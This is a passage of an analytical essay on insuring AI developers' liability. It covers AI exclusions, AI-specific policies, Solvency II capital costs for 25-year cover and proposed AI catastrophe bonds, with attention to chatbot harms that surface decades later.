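AIG has filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to apply it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that she expects insurers to start using such exclusions soon. Verisk confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

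W.R. Berkley proposed one of the broadest exclusions, which applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a customer slipped on a wet floor and alleged that the shop had used an AI model to plan its cleaning rota, the shop could lose its cover for the claim even if the allegation was false.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, opposes broad exclusions like this. He said in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle noted that there have been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often just a new form of an old risk, and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss.

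Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has a commercial reason to want cover to stay broad. But Studer's point is a good one, and it gets stronger with time, because if a bridge fails in 2050, investigators may be unable to tell which of the engineer's 2027 calculations came from a model.

As with pollution, new exclusions do not change older occurrence policies. If an insurer adds an exclusion in January 2027, someone injured in 2026 might still have a policy to claim on in 2050, while someone injured by the same product a year later has none.

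### Policies that name AI

A few insurers have started selling cover written specifically for AI. The table draws on CSIS's survey of the market.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Would it pay for an injury claim first made in 2050? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system performing worse than an agreed standard | Almost certainly not, because bad performance normally shows up while the policy is running |
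| Testudo | Lawsuits against mid-sized and large companies that use generative AI | Only if the buyer still has the cover in 2050 |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | Probably only if the buyer still has the cover, and perhaps not for injury |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI products that pass its safety standard, up to $50 million | Probably only if the buyer still has the cover |
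| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | No, because these risks don't include injury |
| CFC | AI risks, through wording added to seven existing products | Depends on the product, but probably only if the buyer still has the cover |
| PICC (China) | Infringement of intellectual property, portrait and reputation rights | No, because these risks don't include injury |

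CSIS describes only Testudo's policy as claims-made. The answers for Armilla, AIUC and CFC are based on the assumption that their policies are also claims-made, since insurers usually sell professional and cyber liability cover that way. If one of them sells occurrence cover instead, its answer could be yes.

Keeping a claims-made policy in force until 2050 could be harder for AI than for most products. This is because AIUC requires outside evaluations every quarter, and a company that stopped running the model in 2031 would have nothing left to evaluate.

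Most of these policies are also meant for customers other than frontier developers. Testudo sells to companies that use AI, and AIUC's best-known policyholder is ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. AXA XL's cover is only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, which could in principle include a frontier developer. Even AIUC's $50 million limit is a thirtieth of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

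### Why the limits are low

The Geneva Association also tested generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk. According to CSIS's summary, AI failed three, had significant problems with five and passed one. Two of the failures were the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information. CSIS gives the third as the average size of a loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another.

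Insurers would struggle to set premiums for AI risks because past losses vary too widely for an average to be useful. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to imitate its executives, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit.

Developers are partly responsible for insurers' lack of information. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because of what hackers could do with it, which seems sensible. But analysts at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models at all, because releases are restricted and public tests are now too easy for the best models.

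CSIS considers insurers' inability to inspect AI systems the most basic problem and recommends licensing independent organizations to check them. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing idea, paid for the report, but insurers would have trouble pricing a product they can't inspect regardless of who funded the research.

The largest possible loss depends heavily on how many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million because of AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the customers use one model and a single defect causes all the losses, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

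Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reinsurance helps less than usual with such a mistake, because the reinsurer may cover many insurers whose customers all use the same model.

Hidden harm could worsen the accumulation of claims under claims-made policies. If one news story reveals twenty years of injuries, the victims may all sue within a year or two, and their claims would fall on the insurers providing cover at that time. Occurrence policies would spread the same claims over the years in which people were hurt.

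CSIS seems to overstate how much easier cyber losses are to contain than AI losses. It argues that a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software, but in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at businesses around the world on the same day. Shared models are a good reason for low limits, but insurers have faced a similar risk from shared software for years and still sell cyber cover.

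### Could limits reach billions by 2030?

Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions of dollars are reachable by 2030. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a separate AI insurance market to develop as the cyber insurance market did.

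Large limits are normal where insurers understand the risk. CSIS notes that a single big company can buy property cover worth several billion dollars. It would normally do this by combining cover from many insurers, so twenty insurers providing $50 million each would make $1 billion.

Demand is also strong. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. More than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Buyers may not pay what they say they would in a survey, and a 10 percent increase in premiums would cover little of a $10 billion loss.

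For the optimists to be right, insurers would need much better records of AI losses, and Trout and colleagues want a voluntary, anonymous incident database to provide them. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to state whether each policy covers AI, as Lloyd's required its underwriters to do for cyber from 2019. Insurers would also need a way to check a developer's claims about its safety work. Finally, they would need to prevent a single defect from causing huge losses for all of them at once, which is difficult when an insurer that covers part of OpenAI's risk may also insure thousands of businesses that use OpenAI's models.

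If OpenAI really had $300 million of cover in late 2025, reaching $1 billion by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 26 percent a year. Starting from AIUC's $50 million in 2026, the limit would have to more than double every year. Cyber insurance took roughly two decades to grow from small niche policies into a mainstream product. The forecast isn't absurd, because AI insurers can copy a lot of that work and AI is spreading faster, but it looks optimistic for frontier developers, whose worst losses are the hardest to limit.

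Even if the forecast comes true, higher limits will mostly help with large losses that surface quickly. Without twenty more renewals after 2030, the developer would have cover for the child's 2050 lawsuit only if an insurer had agreed in advance to accept claims for decades after the 2030 policy ended, or had sold the developer occurrence cover in 2026.

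## What it costs an insurer to stand behind a claim for 25 years

An insurer that sells a developer occurrence cover in 2026 has to be able to pay claims in 2051. A rare, very large claim would exceed the premium, and the insurer would have to pay the rest from capital, the money it holds beyond what it expects to owe. Shareholders who supply that capital want a return on it every year, whether or not anyone sues.

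### How European rules put a price on a promise

The EU's capital rules for insurers come from *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), usually called Solvency II. Britain kept a version of them after it left the EU. Both sets of rules require an insurer to make three calculations.

The first is a best estimate of future payments. The insurer weights each possible payment by its probability and discounts the total for the interest its money will earn in the meantime. Regulators publish the interest rates. For early 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/349* (2026) lists 3.259 percent a year for a euro claim due in 25 years and 4.604 percent for one in sterling.

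The insurer then adds a risk margin. If the insurer got into trouble, another company might have to take over its policies, and the margin would pay that company for the capital it needed until the last claim was settled. At Lloyd's, syndicates passed on old asbestos claims for premiums that were far too small, the kind of underpricing a risk margin should help prevent.

Finally, the insurer needs capital. Its solvency capital requirement (SCR) is the amount that would cover its losses over the next year in all but the worst 0.5 percent of cases.

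The formula for the risk margin, in the form that Britain uses and the EU is adopting, is:

RM = CoC × the sum, over each future year t, of SCR(t) × max(λᵗ, floor) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ⁺¹

SCR(t) is the capital the insurer expects to need after t years, and r is the interest rate for that date. CoC is the cost of capital, the yearly return shareholders want on top of ordinary interest. The taper, λ, reduces the capital counted for later years, and the floor limits that reduction.

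### A $1 billion policy

Suppose a developer buys a policy with a $1 billion limit, and there is a 5 percent chance that the insurer will have to pay the full amount in year 25. The expected payment is $50 million, which is worth about $24 million today at 3 percent interest.

Suppose the insurer must hold $500 million of capital for the whole 25 years, and its shareholders want 5 percent a year on top of interest. That costs $25 million a year, which adds up to about $435 million in today's money. The insurer would have to charge about $459 million before expenses, and only a twentieth of that would be for the claim.

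A 5 percent cost of capital is not unusually high. With 3 percent interest, the total return is 8 percent, close to the average of 7.8 percent a year that US property and casualty insurers earned on their capital from 2016 to 2025, based on the yearly figures in the NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026).

At that price, the developer might as well self-insure. About $478 million in safe bonds at 3 percent would grow to $1 billion by year 25, and the developer would keep the money if nobody sued. Insurance would still be better if the claim might come early, because the bonds would be worth only about $642 million after ten years.

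The capital cost also means that the developer saves little on insurance by being careful. If it halved the chance of a claim to 2.5 percent but the insurer still had to hold the same capital, the price would fall by about $12 million, or less than 3 percent.

Official cost-of-capital rates are close to the 5 percent in the example and have been falling. The EU is cutting its rate from 6 to 4.75 percent, which the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) says will reduce the risk margin by about 21 percent. The EU is also adding a taper. Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2026/269* (2026), a Norwegian page that reproduces the new regulation's reasoning, describes a reduction of at least 3.5 percent for each future year, capped at 50 percent. The changes apply from 30 January 2027, according to the law firm Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated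 Regulation* (2026).

Britain set its rate at 4 percent in *The Insurance and Reinsurance Undertakings (Prudential Requirements) Regulations 2023*. The British taper is steeper, at 10 percent a year, but it applies only to "long-term" insurance, which in British law mainly means life insurance. A liability policy counts as general insurance even if the claim arrives 25 years later, so it gets no taper.

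The table applies each set of rules to the same $500 million of capital, with interest at 3 percent and the EU taper at its minimum.

| Rules | Cost of capital | Taper | Risk margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU until 29 January 2027 | 6% | None | $522 million |
| EU from 30 January 2027 | 4.75% | 3.5% a year, up to 50% | $296 million |
| UK, general insurance | 4% | None | $348 million |
| UK, if the policy counted as life insurance | 4% | 10% a year, up to 75% | $161 million |

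The EU reform cuts the risk margin for this policy by 43 percent, about twice the headline figure, because the taper reduces the margin most for distant claims. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, says in its *Final Report on RTS on simplified calculation of the risk margin* (2026) that one purpose of the taper is to lower margins for long-term liabilities.

Lawmakers expect insurers to put the freed capital into investments that help the European economy; they were not trying to make AI cover cheaper. EIOPA has to report by the end of 2028 on where the capital went, including any extra payouts to shareholders. In a separate note on the reform, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) welcomed the taper but warned that the combined cuts could significantly affect insurers' resilience, especially on long-term business. A smaller margin makes 25-year cover cheaper to sell but leaves less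 money to pay claims if the best estimate is too low.

### What diversification changes

The $459 million price assumes that the policy needs its own capital. Insurers normally share capital among many policies, since few of them will have large claims in the same year.

If an insurer sold 100 such policies and the claims were independent, it would expect five claims, and the chance of more than 11 would be about 0.4 percent. The insurer would therefore need capital for about six claims beyond the expected five. At $500 million each, that is $3 billion, or $30 million per policy. But there aren't 100 frontier AI developers, and with only five policies, the insurer would need capital for two claims, or $200 million per policy.

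A large insurer can also spread the risk over its other business, such as home and car insurance. Solvency II's standard formula combines the capital required for different risks with a square-root rule. Suppose an insurer needs $10 billion of capital for everything else, and the AI policy would require $500 million on its own. If the risks are unrelated, the total in billions is the square root of 10² + 0.5², or about $10.01 billion, so the AI policy adds only about $12 million. It adds much more if the losses tend to occur together.

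| How the insurer holds the policy | Capital it adds | Cost of that capital today | Price with the expected claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | $500 million | $435 million | $459 million |
| One of five independent policies | $200 million | $174 million | $198 million |
| One of 100 independent policies | $30 million | $26 million | $50 million |
| In a large insurer, unrelated to its other risks | $12 million | $11 million | $35 million |
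| In a large insurer, 25% correlation | $137 million | $119 million | $143 million |
| In a large insurer, 50% correlation | $259 million | $226 million | $250 million |

The same promise could reasonably cost $35 million or $250 million, depending on a correlation that nobody has measured. AI has no record comparable to the market data that regulators use for ordinary risks. The new EU rules, for example, cut the assumed correlation between two investment risks from 50 to 25 percent after EIOPA found that the largest moves in each had not happened at the same time.

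The correlation probably isn't zero, since many of the insurer's other customers may use the same model, and its investments could suffer too. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A slow psychological injury seems much less likely to crash the economy, so late harms may be easier to diversify than a sudden disaster.

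### When a one-year test requires no capital

The $500 million in the example is an assumption. A strict one-year test of this policy alone could require no capital at all.

If bad news is equally likely to arrive in any year, a 5 percent chance over 25 years is about 0.2 percent a year. An insurer that only has to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of years doesn't have to hold capital against an event that happens in 0.2 percent of them. Without a capital requirement there is no risk margin, so the insurer could sell the policy for its expected cost of $24 million.

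Suppose it does, and in year ten researchers prove that the product causes a disease, which makes the full claim certain. By then the premium has grown to about $32 million. The insurer will owe $1 billion in 15 years, which has a present value of about $642 million. Unless it has another $610 million, it is insolvent, even though it met the requirement every year.

The test can also penalize an insurer for diversifying. With two such independent policies, the chance of bad news in a given year is about 0.4 percent, so the requirement is still zero. With three, the chance is about 0.6 percent, and the insurer must hold capital for a full claim. An insurer could avoid the requirement by keeping each rare risk in a separate company, but that would undo the pooling that makes insurance safe.

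Even when the test works as intended, an insurer with exactly a one in 200 (0.5 percent) chance of failing each year has about a 12 percent chance of failing at some point in 25 years. Most insurers hold more capital than the minimum, but someone with a claim in 2051 depends on the insurer continuing to do so.

### What the actual rules add

Most European insurers use the standard formula, which applies fixed factors to an insurer's premiums and reserves in each line of business. Because it doesn't test policies one at a time, it avoids a capital requirement of zero. For general liability reserves, it assumes a standard deviation of 11 percent and multiplies it by three, so a $24 million reserve needs about $8 million of capital before diversification.

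That is less than 2 percent of the $500 million in the example. The factors suit a large book of ordinary claims, such as customers slipping on wet floors, where reserves might turn out a third too low, but not a single policy that will cost either nothing or $1 billion. The formula's separate charge for liability catastrophes also depends on premiums, not policy limits. An insurer that wrongly thinks the chance of a claim is 1 percent will set a smaller reserve and so be required to hold less capital.

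Larger insurers can ask their supervisor to approve an internal model. A good model would include the $1 billion limit and its links to other policies, but it would still have to produce a one-year, 1-in-200 figure.

Solvency II also requires an own-risk and solvency assessment, in which an insurer considers risks that the formula misses and looks more than one year ahead. Supervisors can demand extra capital if the formula badly understates an insurer's risk. In practice, these assessments usually cover only the few years of a business plan, so an insurer could easily describe a claim expected in 2051 without setting aside any money for it.

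Climate change is an exception, and regulators could treat other risks the same way. The EU now requires insurers with material exposure to examine long-term climate scenarios and to have procedures against relying too heavily on past data. The Actuarial Association of Europe argues that such forward-looking analysis should apply to all material risks. Late AI harm seems an obvious candidate, since there is even less past data on it.

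Stress tests avoid the probability problem by assuming a disaster and estimating its cost, so an insurer can't dismiss a scenario for having only a 0.2 percent chance of happening. Trout and colleagues want British and US authorities and Lloyd's to commission such scenarios for AI. A test that covered only sudden failures would miss the late claims, so at least one scenario would need to start with the discovery of an injury that happened years earlier.

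Reinsurance can reduce the capital requirement, but insurers sometimes buy it mainly to satisfy the formula. According to the text of the new regulation published by the Council of the EU, some contracts cover only the formula's extreme scenarios and give little protection against milder, more likely losses. The regulation will limit capital relief to the risk the insurer has passed on. It will also make it easier to count adverse development cover, which pays if old claims cost more than the insurer reserved. This cover could help an AI insurer in 2040 if any reinsurer is willing to sell it.

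US state regulators instead use risk-based capital, a formula that applies charges to an insurer's investments, reserves and premiums and combines most of them with a square-root rule. They intervene more strongly as the insurer's capital falls below successive set multiples of the result. US insurers generally can't discount liability reserves for interest, so the reserve in the example would be $50 million instead of $24 million. But there is no separate risk margin, and the reserve charges are based on how inaccurate insurers' past reserves have been, which may be of little use for a new kind of harm.

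Rating agencies can matter more than regulators, because many large companies won't buy from an insurer with a weak rating. AM Best's capital model tests insurers at several levels, the strictest being a one-in-250-year loss. This policy's chance of bad news is about one in 490 each year, so even the strictest test would not capture this policy by itself. An analyst who noticed a large promise missing from the model could mark the insurer down for it.

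### Where the 5 percent comes from

None of these calculations can establish whether the chance of a claim is 5 percent. If it is 1 percent, the expected claim is worth about $5 million today, and if it is 20 percent, about $96 million. If an insurer holds $500 million in either case, its price would vary only from $440 million to $531 million. An insurer that holds no capital could charge a twentieth of what it should if it assumes 1 percent and the true chance is 20 percent.

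Insurers usually estimate the chance of a loss from past events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fails for frontier AI because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts who study only the first group tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

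The method builds on an exercise from the US terrorism insurance program, in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. The instructions specify the wind direction and which neighborhoods the cloud would reach. Insurers then work out what they would owe for damaged property, lost business and workers' medical bills.

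Carpenter and colleagues would have one group write AI scenarios in similar detail. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely each scenario is over a given period and how much it would cost. An agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the results and repeat the process with a new scenario. Separating the groups seems sensible, because the people who write a frightening scenario shouldn't also decide how likely it is.

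The calculation multiplies the yearly chance of each event by its average cost. For the policy in the example, 0.2 percent of $1 billion is about $2 million a year. An analyst who skips the exercise might still include some of the imagined risks informally. If the analyst includes 30 percent of them, the estimate will be too low by the other 70 percent, or about $1.4 million a year for a risk of this size.

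The method's estimates can't be checked, because the imagined events haven't happened. Carpenter and colleagues allow for this by adding random errors to the underwriters' estimates, which makes the result less certain but leaves the average correct. This is optimistic, because underwriters who read the same reports and talk to the same experts could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

The model also concentrates on sudden jumps in losses and deliberately leaves out risks that change slowly, so it is a poor fit for an injury that builds up over twenty years of chatbot use. A scenario writer could get around this by treating the discovery of the injury as the event. For example, a large study in 2041 might link childhood chatbot use to a disorder in adults, and 100,000 people might sue within two years. Underwriters could probably say something useful about what those lawsuits would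 cost. Their estimate of the chance that a study would find such a link would be much weaker, but writing it down would let others challenge it.

### How much cover the whole market could provide

Trout estimates that any one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover across all its policies. The figure is rough and based on the largest policies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No AI developer is known to have close to that much cover.

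US property and casualty insurers together have far more money than that. Trout puts their surplus (assets minus liabilities) at about $1.1 trillion, using 2023 data, and the NAIC reports that it reached a record $1.27 trillion by the end of 2025. But the same money also backs everyone's car, home and business policies. Trout estimates that the limits on all those policies add up to between $30 trillion and $45 trillion. Insurers can sell that much coverage only because they never expect to pay every limit at once.

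If five developers each bought $20 billion of cover and one shared flaw led to full claims on all five policies, insurers would owe $100 billion, or about 8 percent of the 2025 surplus. The industry could survive that, since natural disasters cost US insurers roughly $100 billion in 2025 and their surplus still grew. The damage would be much worse if a few insurers had sold most of the AI cover.

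AI cover is less attractive to insurers than hurricane cover of the same size because it lasts longer. After a one-year hurricane policy expires and the insurer has paid any claims, it can use the capital to back another policy at a new price. A 25-year policy commits the capital at the original price, even if scientists find in year five that the risk is ten times what the insurer thought. If insurers hold capital equal to half the policy limits, as in the example, five $20 billion policies would tie up $50 billion until 2051. Insurers have that much capital, but they would have to prefer this use of it to selling policies they can reprice every January. Outside investors could provide some of the money, but they may be even less willing to commit it for that long.

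## Catastrophe bonds for AI disasters

Catastrophe bonds are securities whose buyers lose principal if a defined disaster happens. Outside investors already risk billions of dollars on hurricanes and earthquakes by buying them. In January 2026 two writers proposed that AI developers sell similar bonds. These could raise money for a sudden disaster, but catastrophe bonds usually last only a few years, so investors would have their money back long before anyone sued over an injury that took decades to surface.

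### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose an insurer wants $200 million of protection against Florida hurricanes for three years. The insurer, called the sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only for this deal. Investors buy $200 million of bonds from the vehicle, which invests the money (the collateral) in safe assets such as Treasury bills. The sponsor pays the vehicle a premium of perhaps 6 percent a year, or $12 million. The vehicle passes this on to the investors as a coupon, on top of the interest from the collateral.

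If no qualifying hurricane hits before the bonds mature, the investors get their $200 million back. If one does, the vehicle pays some or all of the money to the sponsor. The sponsor doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay, because the vehicle already has the cash.

A catastrophe bond's trigger is the defined event that releases the money. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) found that 81 percent of the quarter's new bonds by value used an indemnity trigger, which depends on the sponsor's own losses. Another 15 percent used an industry loss index, which adds up losses across many insurers. About 3 percent used a purely parametric trigger, which depends on a measurement such as wind speed or air pressure.

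Bonds with parametric triggers pay quickly, but the payouts don't always match the damage. When Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in July 2024, the air pressure didn't fall low enough to trigger the country's $150 million bond. Hurricane Melissa met the conditions in October 2025, and Jamaica received the full amount.

### A large market with few cyber bonds

Investors had $67.6 billion in catastrophe bonds in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. Evans (2026) reports in *Catastrophe bond market keeps record pace after above-average Q3* that sponsors had issued $22 billion of bonds since January, including $948 million in the third quarter. The market is about 5 percent the size of US property and casualty insurers' surplus. Investors worldwide have far more money than insurers do, but have put little of it into these bonds.

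Most catastrophe bonds cover storms and earthquakes. Cyber bonds, which an AI bond would more closely resemble, came to $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. That was about 2 percent of the $61.3 billion total in Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

In November 2026, the insurer Beazley was seeking at least $200 million from its fifth cyber bond (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). But few companies have followed. Analysts at the rating agency S&P, quoted by Artemis, found no new sponsors of cyber bonds in 2025 and thought that two earlier ones, Axis Capital and Swiss Re, were unlikely to renew.

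Investors have charged a lot for cyber risk. They compare bonds by the multiple, which is the coupon, excluding interest on the collateral, divided by the expected annual loss. AM Best put the multiples on Beazley's $300 million cyber bond at 5.1 to 8.5, down from 10.5 to 11.3 on its 2024 bonds. The average for property bonds in 2025 was 2.97. AM Best thought investors might still be charging extra for novelty, while executives at Gallagher Securities thought this premium had largely gone (Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded*).

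Nobody appears to have issued a bond for AI liability. Artemis lists terrorism, cyber risk and healthcare among the risks that bonds covered in the first half of 2026, but not AI liability. None of the newest deals on its website in late November is identified as an AI bond. Some small private deals don't disclose what they cover, so one could exist without outsiders knowing. A cyber bond might pay after a hacking campaign run by AI agents, depending on its terms, but it wouldn't compensate someone made ill by a chatbot.

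### What five developers could buy for $50 million a year

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose AI catastrophe bonds in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Weil is a law professor. Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that quantifies AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*. He could profit if investors started needing such estimates.

Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge tied to a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of its safety practices. The index could draw on the work of evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits. Developers with better scores would pay less, much as companies with good credit ratings borrow more cheaply.

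A $600 million bond from North Carolina, issued in 2025, is a partial precedent. GARP (2025) describes it as the first catastrophe bond to reward measures that reduce risk before a disaster. But an inspector can judge a house's resistance to wind more easily than a chatbot's long-term effect on its users.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year, equivalent to losing all of it once every 50 years on average. To compensate investors for the uncertainty, they add four to six times that loss, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. The coupon is therefore five to seven times the expected loss, a ratio Artemis calls the multiple.

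They also assume that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, since such companies already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. The total of $50 million is 14 percent of $357 million and 10 percent of $500 million, so it would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Expected annual loss | Multiple | Coupon | Collateral that $50 million a year supports |
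|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.29, the average for new bonds in the second quarter of 2026 | 4.6% | $1.09 billion |
| 2% | 5, the proposal's low end | 10% | $500 million |
| 2% | 7, the proposal's high end | 14% | $357 million |
| 2% | 11.3, the highest on Beazley's 2024 bonds | 22.6% | $221 million |
| 4% | 5 | 20% | $250 million |

The multiple of five to seven seems reasonable because it is close to what Beazley paid. The 2 percent is a guess, and Reti and Weil call the true probability highly uncertain.

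Five developers would have to share the $500 million, a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. If each issued its own bond and paid $10 million a year in coupons, it would get $71 million to $100 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At the same coupon rates, a market that size would cost the developers $300 million to $700 million a year.

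The largest developers could afford this, but they might see little benefit in it. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, so $100 million of cover would make little difference to it. The surcharge might not change its behaviour much either, because if a bad safety score added four percentage points to the coupon on $100 million, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year.

### A harm found in year 25

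Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in 2027 and sells a three-year catastrophe bond the same year. The chatbot slowly injures some of its users, but researchers don't discover this until 2052, 22 years after the bond matures. Three years is not unusually short for a catastrophe bond. None of the scheduled maturities that Artemis charted at the end of June 2026 fell after the second quarter of 2030.

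In their AI Frontiers article, Reti and Weil discuss three triggers: damages awarded by a court, a measurable event, and total AI losses across the industry. The table applies each to the first bond and to another the developer might sell in 2051.

| Bond trigger | Bond sold in 2027, maturing in 2030 | Bond sold in 2051, maturing in 2054 |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | Pays nothing, because nobody has sued | Pays if a court rules by 2054 and the terms cover the 2027 chatbot |
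| Measurable event | Pays nothing unless the event happens by 2030 | Pays if the terms count the discovery of an injury as the event |
| AI losses across the industry | Pays nothing for this injury, because nobody has counted it | Pays if recorded losses pass the threshold by 2054 |

A court award is the most accurate trigger for a catastrophe bond, but also the slowest. Clarence Borel sued asbestos manufacturers in 1969, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1973. A three-year bond could have matured before the case ended.

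Measurable events are easier to define for a cyberattack than for a slow injury. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI autonomously gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, which might happen in minutes. A bond for psychological harm could pay out if a health agency found that chatbots cause a particular disorder. But researchers might disagree for years, and investors would gain or lose money depending on the finding.

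An industry-wide trigger avoids arguments about which developer caused a loss. However, someone still has to decide which losses AI caused, and the total may take decades to settle, as it has for asbestos. Reti and Weil also point out that this trigger could weaken developers' incentive to be careful, since they would share the cost of one another's failures.

In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) make a similar proposal that would let each developer write its own trigger. They expect investors to demand a higher return if the trigger is vague or too narrow. This seems right for vague triggers but wrong for narrow ones. Investors would readily accept a low return on a bond that almost nothing could trigger, even though it would leave victims with nothing.

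Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measurable event would move the collateral into escrow, and the vehicle would pay it out once a court confirmed that the developer was liable. This could help people who fall ill long after a sudden disaster. If attackers used an AI model to plan a chemical release in 2028, the release could move the money into escrow before the bond matured. A trust could then invest it for people who developed cancer later. At 3 percent interest, $500 million would grow to about $900 million in 20 years. The trust's managers would still have to guess how many people would fall ill, as the managers of the asbestos trusts did.

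### Keeping the money for 25 years

The fund manager Twelve Securis notes in an article in Artemis's report that some private deals let a sponsor keep collateral past the expected maturity when a disaster has already happened and the losses are still coming in. Such an extension wouldn't help with the 2027 chatbot, because in 2030 nobody would know there was a loss to wait for. A bond for hidden harms would have to lock up the money from the start.

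Keeping $500 million in the vehicle for an extra 22 years, from 2030 until 2052, would cost the developer $1.1 billion at a 10 percent coupon and $330 million even at 3 percent.

As with a 25-year insurance policy, the developer might do better to save the money. If it paid the $50 million yearly coupon into its own fund, the fund would reach $500 million in just under nine years at 3 percent interest. The catastrophe bond is better only if a disaster comes early, and a three-year bond already provides that protection.

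A developer could also replace each bond with a new one when it matures. It would need eight more three-year bonds to stay covered from 2030 to 2054. But as with claims-made insurance, it could lose that cover at any renewal once investors suspected that the 2027 chatbot was harmful.

### How investors take on slower claims

Investors accept some liability risks that take longer to settle. Evans describes a growing market in casualty insurance-linked securities, which pass insurers' liability risks to investors. These are usually funds or sidecars, which are vehicles whose investors take a share of an insurer's premiums and claims.

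Suppose a sidecar takes a fifth of an insurer's liability policies for one year. It receives $20 million in premiums, and investors add $10 million of collateral. Over five years it pays $9 million in claims. The insurer then estimates that the remaining claims will cost $6 million, keeps that amount and takes back the liability. The investors leave with $15 million plus any investment earnings. If those policies produce another $30 million in claims in 2052, the insurer must pay them.

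This resembles how Lloyd's syndicates passed on their old claims. It can work well for falls and car crashes, because insurers have decades of data on how quickly they pay such claims. But if nobody has discovered an injury by year five, the estimate might be zero, and the investors would take their profit and leave the insurer with the whole late loss.

The market seems to be moving towards risks whose claims take longer to emerge. Brad Adderley, a lawyer at Appleby, told Artemis that he was seeing more casualty sidecars and catastrophe bonds for casualty business. His firm advises on such deals, so he has a commercial reason to be optimistic. However, Artemis recorded no new bonds for non-catastrophe risks in the second quarter of 2026.

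### Why investors might stay away

Many investors like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but a serious AI disaster probably would. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT came out. Bond investors could therefore lose their principal just as their shares were falling.

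Reti and Weil reply that investors could also bet against technology stocks. But suppose a fund buys $100 million of AI bonds with a 12 percent coupon and sells $100 million of technology shares short. If those shares rise by 12 percent in a year without a disaster, the loss on the short sale cancels the whole coupon. Options would limit the loss, but they cost money. The problem is smaller for harm that surfaces late, since a discovery in 2052 about an old chatbot might ruin one developer without moving the whole market.

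Full collateral also makes bonds expensive. An insurer needed $200 million of capital for each of the five independent $1 billion policies in the earlier example, but a bond needs the full $1 billion because its collateral can't back anything else. Trout and colleagues say this cost is why catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. In return, the collateral is available even if every insurer fails. This would be worth most to someone with a claim in 2051, but an ordinary bond would have returned its collateral to investors by then.

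Developers also know much more about their models than investors do. A developer that privately thought its next model was dangerous would be the most eager to sell a bond. Audits could reduce this problem, and a law that made every developer buy cover would prevent the safest ones from opting out. Telling investors more may also help. AM Best thought Beazley and Chubb might have got better prices on their cyber bonds partly because they had disclosed more about their portfolios and risk models.

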